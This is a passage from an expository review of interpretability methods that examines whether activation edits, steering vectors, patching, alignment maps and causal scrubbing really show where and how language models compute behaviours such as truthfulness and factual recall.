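But the comparison with random heads wasn't fair. The probes and the steering vectors both depend on how a head's activations differ between true and false answers. If the difference is small or noisy, the head gets both a poor probe score and a poor steering vector. Editing the random heads may therefore have worked badly because their steering vectors were poor, rather than because of where the heads are.

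Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, with the aim of making the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The two kinds of edit change the residual stream $r$ as follows:

$$r_{\text{usual}} = r + \alpha\sum_{h} W_h\theta_h, \qquad r_{\text{optimised}} = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h} W_h b_h$$

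Both sums run over the heads being edited in a layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. In the usual edit, the vector $\theta_h$ comes from the average activations and the strength $\alpha$ is fixed. In the optimised edit, training sets the vector $b_h$, and trained weights $a$ determine how the strength depends on $o$, the combined output of the layer's heads.

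They also trained a similar edit that could use any head, as a benchmark for the best possible result. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, though it changes only the matrices through which attention writes to the residual stream, and each only in a very limited way. With optimised edits, the 16 selected heads came close to this benchmark, but in many cases the same random heads that had done so badly before did too. Measured by the answers the model wrote, the selected heads no longer had an advantage over the random ones.

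Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour. To check, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. The edits at five heads matched the benchmark, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If someone had tested only one of these five heads, the result would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in a single head.

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of true and false answers. A model can assign a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still generate something else, because both probabilities may be very low. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", even if not for what it generates, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

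### Where an edit works and where the network computes

Optimising an edit can make it succeed at a component that doesn't produce the behaviour, as a toy network with two heads shows. The network answers truthfully when the sum of the heads' outputs is positive. Head 1 outputs +1 on questions the network will answer truthfully and −1 on the others, while head 2 always outputs 0. The usual edit at head 1 adds the difference between its two values, 2, which turns −1 into +1 and makes the network answer truthfully. At head 2 the difference is 0, so the usual edit does nothing. An optimised edit can add 2 at head 2, which works just as well as the edit at head 1.

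Someone who tried only the usual edit would wrongly conclude that head 2 can't control truthfulness. With only the optimised edit, they would see no difference between the heads, even though head 1 alone determines whether the unedited network's answers are true.

The optimised edits are therefore strong evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where a behaviour is produced, but much weaker evidence about whether truthfulness has a location. Wang and Veitch also conclude that truthfulness doesn't appear to be localizable, but this goes further than their experiments support, because the toy network would give the same results.

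The main reply to them is that an optimised edit may write new behaviour into the network instead of revealing how the old behaviour works. The details of their method support this. They trained the edits on 6,560 pairs of answers, so an edit could learn a good deal about truthfulness that its location did not previously handle. As they describe the method, the restriction to certain heads applies only to $b_h$, the part that writes. An edit to one head can still adjust its strength using the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, which is closer to adding a small new component to the head than to amplifying it.

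An edit like this would probably succeed whether or not the head normally matters for truthfulness, so its success is little evidence that the head does matter (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The usual edit is somewhat better evidence about the unedited network, because it uses a difference that already exists in the head's activations. But the probes selected the heads for that same difference, which made the edit more likely to succeed.

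Wang and Veitch reply that they can see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localized if editing a random location works just as well. This is persuasive if the goal is control. The success of random edits is also a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads, because changes elsewhere could make the model untruthful without affecting those heads. But a mechanistic explanation has to identify where the model's truthfulness is normally determined, and a successful edit shows only that changing a location can make the model truthful.

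To test the second claim, a researcher has to interfere with what the head already does, for example by ablating it or giving it its value from another run. Even that may not reveal a single location. Yavuz used replacement values from real runs and still often found two non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each change the same answer.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studies how to make models that handle images and text forget particular people, distinguishes parts that are causally involved in a behaviour from parts where an edit can change what the model has stored. To choose which layers to edit, it supplements causal tracing with tests on the weights themselves, including transplanting weights. It reports that the chosen layers were important for removing the targeted people selectively.

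### Can the right location make an edit harder to undo?

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, suggests that localization sometimes improves an edit, though the benefit may not appear until someone tries to recover the knowledge. Localization shouldn't help if an edit would work at almost any location.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing identifies the wrong parts of a model to edit. It finds parts with a large effect on the output, which tend to be those that turn knowledge into an answer. If an edit changes only those parts, the knowledge remains in earlier layers, and another kind of prompt may still bring it out. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the MLP layers that look up the fact. For a dataset of the sports played by 1,567 athletes, they trained probes on each layer and chose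 the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they traced which MLP layers supplied information to the parts that produce the answer.

They then fine-tuned three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared edits restricted to the lookup layers with edits restricted to locations from causal tracing, edits restricted to random locations, and unrestricted edits. Most of the restricted edits could change the same number of weights, so differences between those edits weren't simply due to their size.

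When Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format not used in training, only edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent. After these edits, the models gave the new answer over 40% more often than after edits to any other location. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

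This is better evidence for a location than the success of the original edit, because the two accounts predict different results. If the edit changed the place where the model looks up the sport, the change should appear however someone asks. If it changed only a part that formats the answer, the change may not appear in a new format. Guo and colleagues also used probes and found that the old answer was almost fully readable in the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing, and least readable after edits to the lookup layers. That result is less independent, because they had used probes to choose the lookup layers for this dataset.

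The advantage didn't always appear. For instance, when the task was to change the sport of everyone who played basketball, edits to most locations worked about equally well, with edits to the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple choice. The retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all, regardless of the edit's location.

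Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models looked up facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights to memorise personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset. They divided the people into six groups and randomly assigned each group 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and remember the other three.

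The researchers could now check whether a method changed the right weights. They measured the chance that the method altered a randomly chosen weight from the right set more strongly than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. An "oracle" that was given the right weights and could edit only those scored 0.915.

Yet the method that scored 0.515 suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the oracle, although it did somewhat more damage to the model's general abilities. Researchers who looked only at the model's outputs would have had no reason to suspect that the method was hardly targeting the right weights. This is probably the clearest evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where a behaviour is produced, because here the location was known.

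Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details by training the models to answer questions about other people. The oracle leaked the least for email addresses, but it was no more resistant than the best existing method for numerical details such as phone numbers. In the larger model, another method leaked no phone numbers.

This result and those of Guo and colleagues suggest that a correct location can make unlearning more durable. Boglioni and colleagues don't show that current methods can find the location, since they gave it to the oracle. They also acknowledge that ordinary training may not confine a memory to a small set of weights, in which case a localization method might have no such set to find.

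### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers have defined success differently across these experiments. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it made the false answer more likely than the true one. By that standard, constrained fine-tuning succeeded on 99.1% of the original prompts in GPT-2 XL but only 48.7% of the paraphrases. It often changed the response to one sentence and little else. ROME did far better on paraphrases, which is why its results seemed to be evidence about how the model stores facts.

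Testing an edit on paraphrases doesn't show whether the model's answers also change for claims that follow from the edited one. Someone who believed that the Space Needle was in Paris would also accept that it was in France and that a visitor from London could get there by train. A ROME edit doesn't reliably carry over even to the same statement in reverse. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. So ROME changes what the model retrieves when it processes a particular name, which is narrower than changing a fact as people usually understand it.

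The standard tests also made edits look more successful than they were. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but when Yang and colleagues tested the edited Llama-2-7b-chat as they would any question-answering system, the average was 38.5%.

They traced the gap to four testing practices. Researchers used the same prompt for the edit and the test. They supplied the correct earlier tokens while the model was answering, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also stopped the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any later errors, and gave credit for partly correct answers. Supplying the correct tokens and cutting off the answer inflated the results most. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gave the right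 name and then kept repeating it.

The 38.5% figure includes some methods that almost never worked under realistic conditions, so it doesn't fairly represent ROME. Yang and colleagues also tested a refined version of ROME on its own, using both their new dataset, QAEdit, and Meng and colleagues' CounterFact.

| Model | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, realistic test | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, realistic test |
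|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99.6% | 83.6% | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 96.5% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | 99.9% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 69.1% |

Under realistic conditions, ROME's success rate on paraphrased questions from QAEdit was between 41% and 57%. Yang and colleagues did not test whether an edit carries over to facts that follow from it, so even these figures cover only the edited answer.

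These results make ROME's original success less impressive, but they don't show that Meng and colleagues had the wrong location, because an edit in the right place can fail if the new value is badly chosen. The results may also be a reason for caution about the near-perfect scores that Hase and colleagues found at almost every layer. Those scores measured the probability of the new answer, and a test of what the model goes on to write might have shown clearer differences between layers.

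Repeated edits did much more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row on QAEdit, the six methods' average success rate was about 9% under realistic conditions, and ROME's was 0.1% on each of the three models. The models edited with ROME also kept less than 3% of their answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller test with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues found that later edits disrupted earlier ones and each new batch worked less well than the last.

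Side effects like these don't necessarily mean that the edit was in the wrong place, because the same weights may also hold other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, the target knowledge could be removed with less damage to the rest when the model stored different pieces of knowledge more separately.

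## Does a successful edit show what the edited part does?

An edit can be in the right place and have exactly the effect an explanation predicted, even though the explanation is wrong about what the edited part does. The edit may have opened a route that the network doesn't normally use. Many other edits that would suggest other explanations may have the same effect. Or the method that matched the explanation to the network may be flexible enough to match almost any explanation.

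### A patch that opens a dormant route

Activation patching often replaces whole neurons, attention heads or layers. But a network may represent a feature as a combination of many neurons, so researchers also patch along a direction, which changes many neurons at once in fixed proportions. If $h$ is the list of activations in the current run, $h'$ the list from another run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

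$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[(h' - h)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the two runs along $v$. The patch removes that difference and leaves the components orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching activations along a direction can work even when that direction plays no part in the network's normal computation. Such a direction combines a disconnected coordinate, which varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant coordinate, which could affect later layers but never varies.

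Suppose $v$ contains the disconnected and dormant directions in proportions $a$ and $b$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and the disconnected coordinate differs by $D$ between the two runs. The bracket is then $aD$, so the patch moves the dormant coordinate by $abD$. This shift is largest when $a = b$, where it equals $D/2$. For example, if the disconnected coordinate, which the network ignores, differs by 2, the patch can move the dormant coordinate, which the network doesn't ignore, by 1.

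In their toy network, three neurons take the values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$ for an input $x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals the input, which reaches it only through $h_3$. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 3.

| What the researcher patches | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
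| $h_3$ | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, both in full | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |

The last patch changes the output as much as patching $h_3$ does, because it sets $h_2$ to 1, a value that no input produces. Patching both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full does nothing, but someone who looked only at the output after the last patch could conclude that the two neurons together carry the input. Makelov and colleagues also describe the last patch's effect as one of two that normally cancel. Patching along the direction $h_1 + h_2$ raises the output by 2, patching along $h_1 - h_2$ lowers it by 2, and patching both neurons in full does both at once.

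The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small when it completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John. Kevin Wang and colleagues report that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. They also found that the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups, contributed nothing significant.

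Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the order of the names. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the effect an explanation predicts. They trained one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then split each into a part that affects the next computation and a part that doesn't.

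| What they patched | Average cut in the preference for the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the network reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that the network ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the network reads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

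A cut of 100% would wipe out the preference on average, and a larger cut would reverse it. The direction in the residual stream still works without its ignored part, as it should if the model uses that direction. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Such directions are easy to find in an MLP because it has fewer outputs than activations. This one has 3,072 activations and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on anything later.

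The same mechanism could explain why ROME can overwrite facts in layers where causal tracing doesn't find them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit. So ROME might work by activating a dormant route through an MLP, whether or not the fact was stored there.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and expect it in every MLP between two parts of a model that pass a feature from one to the other. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied group multiplication, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as an ordinary part of how networks arrange information, and think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

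Wu and colleagues apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the toy network that Makelov's team invented. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction of $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching along the first part alone has only 20% of the effect of patching $h_3$. By this test, $h_3$ would be an illusion, even though it is the one neuron that obviously carries the input.

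The 20% comes from using the first part at its original length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, removes the objection, because the patch then changes the output from 1 to 3, as patching $h_3$ does. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to strengthen the objection. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its activations matters, and both candidates have a part that points along it. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network, which supports the reply's wider point for a different reason. In GPT-2, the MLP has 768 outputs, which give the test more information.

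Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial. Rewriting the same network with rotated neurons could make the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Calling only one of the directions faithful therefore depends on treating the MLP and the residual stream as separate components, which seems reasonable for an explanation that names a component.

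Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. After patching along the MLP direction, the model preferred the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They routinely see much higher interchange accuracies in their own work, such as about 85% in a study of the Alpaca model. They also point out that cutting the model's preference by about 50% can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one answer, and that patching three together would reliably reverse the preference if each cut it by half.

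Both points are fair, but the comparison with the whole layer is stronger evidence than either measure. If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, patching all of it should have moved the model towards the wrong name. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Each direction only had to make the model repeat the other run's answer, and nobody tested it on other facts.

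The two teams disagree more about terminology than about practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so both teams would advise trusting the residual-stream direction and not the MLP direction. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues (2024).

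### Activations outside their normal range

The patch in the toy network works by giving $h_2$ a value that it never has. This suggests a general safeguard of distrusting any edit that pushes activations outside their normal range, but most edits do that. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. An edit that combines the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point produces a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal on its own.

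Grant and colleagues measured the same effect in real models with three common methods: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three moved activations further from normal than ordinary variation would. Some published experiments also multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

An unusual activation created by an edit can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a value, raising it from 2 to 10 makes no difference to them. Grant and colleagues call an unusual activation pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which may produce the expected answer or change behaviour that nobody is measuring. They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. An unusual activation may not matter if the claim is only that the layer can control the answer, but it may refute a claim about which neurons normally do so. Their partial remedy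 is a penalty that keeps patched activations closer to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty did this without reducing accuracy.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether abnormal activations reveal a misleading edit. They hid extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to about 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They could become active only when an edit pushed later layers into an unusual state. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she". After each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched off the hidden pathways. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked by the wrong mechanism.

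They made about 1.4 million edits and scored several warning signs. Each score is the chance that a sign ranks an edit that worked by the wrong mechanism above a genuine success, so guessing gives 0.5. The distance between the edited activations and the nearest normal ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and at most 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, edits that worked by the wrong mechanism were therefore usually closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

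Liu and Chen had more success when they looked at later layers. They forced each later neuron back into its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. A refined version helped in some of these cases, but Liu and Chen consider the problem open.

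Training an edit made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of successful DAS edits got more than half of their effect from those pathways. This shows that optimisation will use a shortcut if one exists, much as optimised edits at random attention heads could make a model truthful. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain such shortcuts, because Liu and Chen built these in.

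They also checked unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual neurons outside their normal range, so this kind of success through the wrong mechanism seems rare there. However, the check would mostly miss a pathway that combines normal neuron values in an unusual way. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on "is" or "are" relied on individual neurons outside their normal range. There, they had prevented DAS from using the direction that carries the information, so 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary experiments.

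### Many vectors that steer alike

A steering vector can be ambiguous even if it works through the network's normal route. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and later layers make the text more formal when $p$ rises but do not use $q$. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −3) then has exactly the same effect on formality, although the last two vectors point in almost opposite directions.

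Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along a vector $v$, the change in the model's outputs is approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) records how much each output responds to each activation. The null space of $J$ contains every vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$, so

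$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$. Behavioural tests can't distinguish them unless some prompt makes the model respond to $v_0$.

The argument is correct but limited. All three vectors in the example have a first coordinate of 1, and any vector with the same effect must too. Behaviour therefore identifies the part of a steering vector that the network uses and leaves only the rest undetermined. A researcher could remove the rest by choosing the shortest vector that has the effect, here (1, 0). The ambiguity matters when someone interprets the vector itself, for instance by measuring its angle to other vectors or using it to monitor the model. For example, a formality detector based on (1, 5) would mostly measure $q$.

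The argument also doesn't establish whether a real model has a null space, or how large it is. To find out, Venkatesh and Kurapath ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, they built a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to it and used classifiers to compare the resulting texts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

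In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, with three of the ten above 0.2. In a test across different kinds of prompts, truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which is far from negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

Small differences like these are informative only if the original vector had a substantial effect, because two vectors that both do nothing to a trait will also score alike. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction, but they give no effect size relative to no steering. This omission matters most for their boldest comparison, between vectors extracted by two different methods. For sentiment in Llama, these vectors were more than 120 degrees apart, yet the texts differed by only 0.19. The two vectors may steer sentiment alike despite pointing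 in very different directions, or neither may steer it much.

The size of the added vector matters too. The random vectors in the main test had length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector had length 10, adding a vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees. The outputs would hardly change, even if every direction affected them.

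In a separate test, they added random perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured how far the model's raw scores for the next token moved. The scores moved 85–105% as far as steering had moved them in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. These vectors therefore don't lie in the null space, because adding a vector from the null space wouldn't move the scores at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so it changes the activations by about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much. Even if every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. Llama's lower ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, probably reflect the effect of removing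 the steering vector.

A more basic problem is that Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from how much activations vary over 200 prompts, not from $J$. They report that it makes up 94% of the activation space in Llama and 86% in Qwen. (By their own formula, the ranks they report, 57 of 4,096 dimensions and 139 of 2,048, would give 98.6% and 93.2%.) The network doesn't necessarily ignore a direction in which activations don't vary. The direction could be dormant, like $h_2$ in the toy network, which never varies but counts double in the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the low-variance space coincides with the null space.

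They do offer a plausible reason why the classifiers detected so little. They compare steering to a steady wind and the added vector to turbulence, which may be just as strong but pushes in no consistent direction. This would explain why random additions rarely change how formal a text is, but it wouldn't make the edits equivalent. Every vector in that test also still contained the whole original vector.

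### A map that does the algorithm's work

DAS and related methods locate each step of an algorithm in the network using an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms a layer's activations so that one part of the result stands for one step. The researcher applies the map, replaces that part with its value from another run, reverses the map and lets the network continue. In standard DAS the map is linear, in effect a rotation of the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs that task.

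Their proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to give each step of the algorithm its own, in the right order, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

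The earlier example of adding three numbers roughly shows how the proof works. Suppose the algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third, but the network has simply memorised every answer. On [1, 3, 5], the map can identify the input from the activations, because no other input produces them. It then calculates 1 + 3 = 4 and stores the result in a slot. A researcher swaps the 4 for a 9 from another run. In reverse, the map calculates the new answer, 9 + 5 = 14, and finds activations that make the network output 14. The swap has exactly the result that the algorithm predicts, although the map added the first two numbers and the network never did.

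Most of the theorem's assumptions are realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep different inputs distinct if one ignores rounding. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps could be learned in practice. They used neural networks as the maps and tested them on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences about two people, like Mary and John in the earlier example, and the algorithm first works out the order in which their names appear. With these non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of inputs, it exceeded 80% in an untrained network.

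These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task, because an untrained language model can't. On an ordinary run, the map and its reverse cancel out, and the model still can't do the task. It gives the "right" answers only when activations are swapped through the map, so the map must have learned the task. If a network that can't complete the sentence can still score 100%, the same score for a trained model is no evidence that it follows the algorithm.

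In a stricter test, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the interchange accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model represents their order. Testing the map on new sentences did not reveal this when the names stayed the same.

### Is it principled to allow only linear maps?

The obvious response is to go back to linear maps, which are too simple to hold a large lookup table. As the Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its own, while an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that models represent information linearly, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

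One reason to favour linear maps, whatever their scores, is that an attention head or MLP can read a linear feature directly, because it begins by multiplying its (rescaled) input by a matrix of weights. It needs further computation to extract a feature that only a complicated map can recover. If the map does that computation, the researcher hasn't shown that the network does it.

But networks may represent some information non-linearly, and a method that allows only linear maps could miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite work on networks that seem to represent certain concepts this way. It can be hard to tell whether an example is non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which looks non-linear to someone expecting a single direction, but the circle fits in a flat, two-dimensional part of the activation space.

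Linear maps can also mislead. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps, too, had learned some of the task. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 was linear and one-dimensional. Restricting the map limits how much of the algorithm it can perform, but doesn't ensure that the network normally uses what the map finds.

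Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what information a network encodes. Requiring maps to be linear seems defensible as a limit on how much computation a map may do, but the claim that all networks represent information linearly needs separate evidence.

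### Comparing with an untrained network

The results on random weights also suggest a control, which is to repeat the whole analysis, including the search for a map, on an untrained network with the same design. If an explanation scores 95% on the trained network and 94% on the untrained one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the score is almost no evidence about what the network learned. Many saliency maps failed a comparison like this.

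*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is about explanations that researchers find in random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they didn't correct for the number of tests, the researchers found activity in the fish's brain, because a few of the thousands of small regions tested will look active by chance. An alignment map can mislead because it has enough freedom to fit the result, and correcting for the number of tests wouldn't be enough to prevent that.

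Unlike a dead fish, a random network still transforms its input, and Sutter and colleagues show that it usually keeps different inputs distinct. So if a probe finds the order of two names in an untrained model, the result may be correct, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to represent that order or that it uses it.

An explanation can do better on the trained network than on an untrained one and still be wrong. The dormant route in GPT-2 depends on information that earlier layers learned to supply, so patching along the same kind of direction in an untrained model would probably fail. The comparison rules out explanations that would fit any network, but it doesn't rule out ones that are wrong about this network.

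### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing is less vulnerable to a flexible map because it replaces everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, then tests whether performance stays the same. But it usually measures average performance, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

Suppose a network answers 100 easy and 100 hard yes-or-no questions. One part gets all the easy questions right. On the hard ones, another part, C, makes the network say "yes" if the question contains a certain word and "no" if it doesn't. The word appears in half of the questions but is unrelated to the correct answer, so the network gets 50 of the hard questions right.

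A researcher proposes that C is irrelevant and tests this with causal scrubbing, which replaces C's activation with its value from a random question. On average, this reverses the answers to half of the hard questions, about 25 from right to wrong and about 25 from wrong to right.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| After scrubbing C | 100 | 50 | 150 |

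If the network is equally confident in all its answers, its average loss doesn't change either. The explanation recovers 100% of performance, even though C determines every answer to a hard question.

The result is defensible if the researcher claimed only to explain why the network performs well, because C contributes nothing to that and is irrelevant in this sense. But the researcher can't ignore C when explaining why the network said "yes" to a particular question, or when predicting what it will do on a new set of questions where the word happens to go with the right answer.

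About 50 of the 200 answers change after scrubbing, so comparing the network's answer to each question before and after would expose the error. A researcher who wants to explain the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, should therefore score the explanation on whether it preserves each output, not only on how many outputs are correct.

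## Do explanations help to predict edits that have not been run?

An explanation that correctly predicted the result of one edit may not help predict the next. Researchers can test this by giving someone the explanation, asking what the network will do on a changed input, and comparing the answers with those of someone who never saw the explanation. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps people predict a network's behaviour on changed inputs. Tests of it usually edit the input, not the network, so they suit claims about which features of a prompt or image matter.

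### Early tests with people

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested a popular way of explaining single units in image networks (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a program adjusts to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Supporters believed that such images isolate what causes the unit to respond. Photographs seem less suited to this because a unit that responds to photographs of dogs could be responding to the eyes or the whole face.

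Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 67% of the time if they had seen feature visualizations of the unit, 67% if they had seen ordinary photographs that strongly activated it, and 60% if they had seen neither. A simple rule, choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture, was right 63% of the time.

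So the visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Without the comparison group, 67% would have looked like much better evidence of understanding. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this result, since two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with the visualizations and 73% with photographs.

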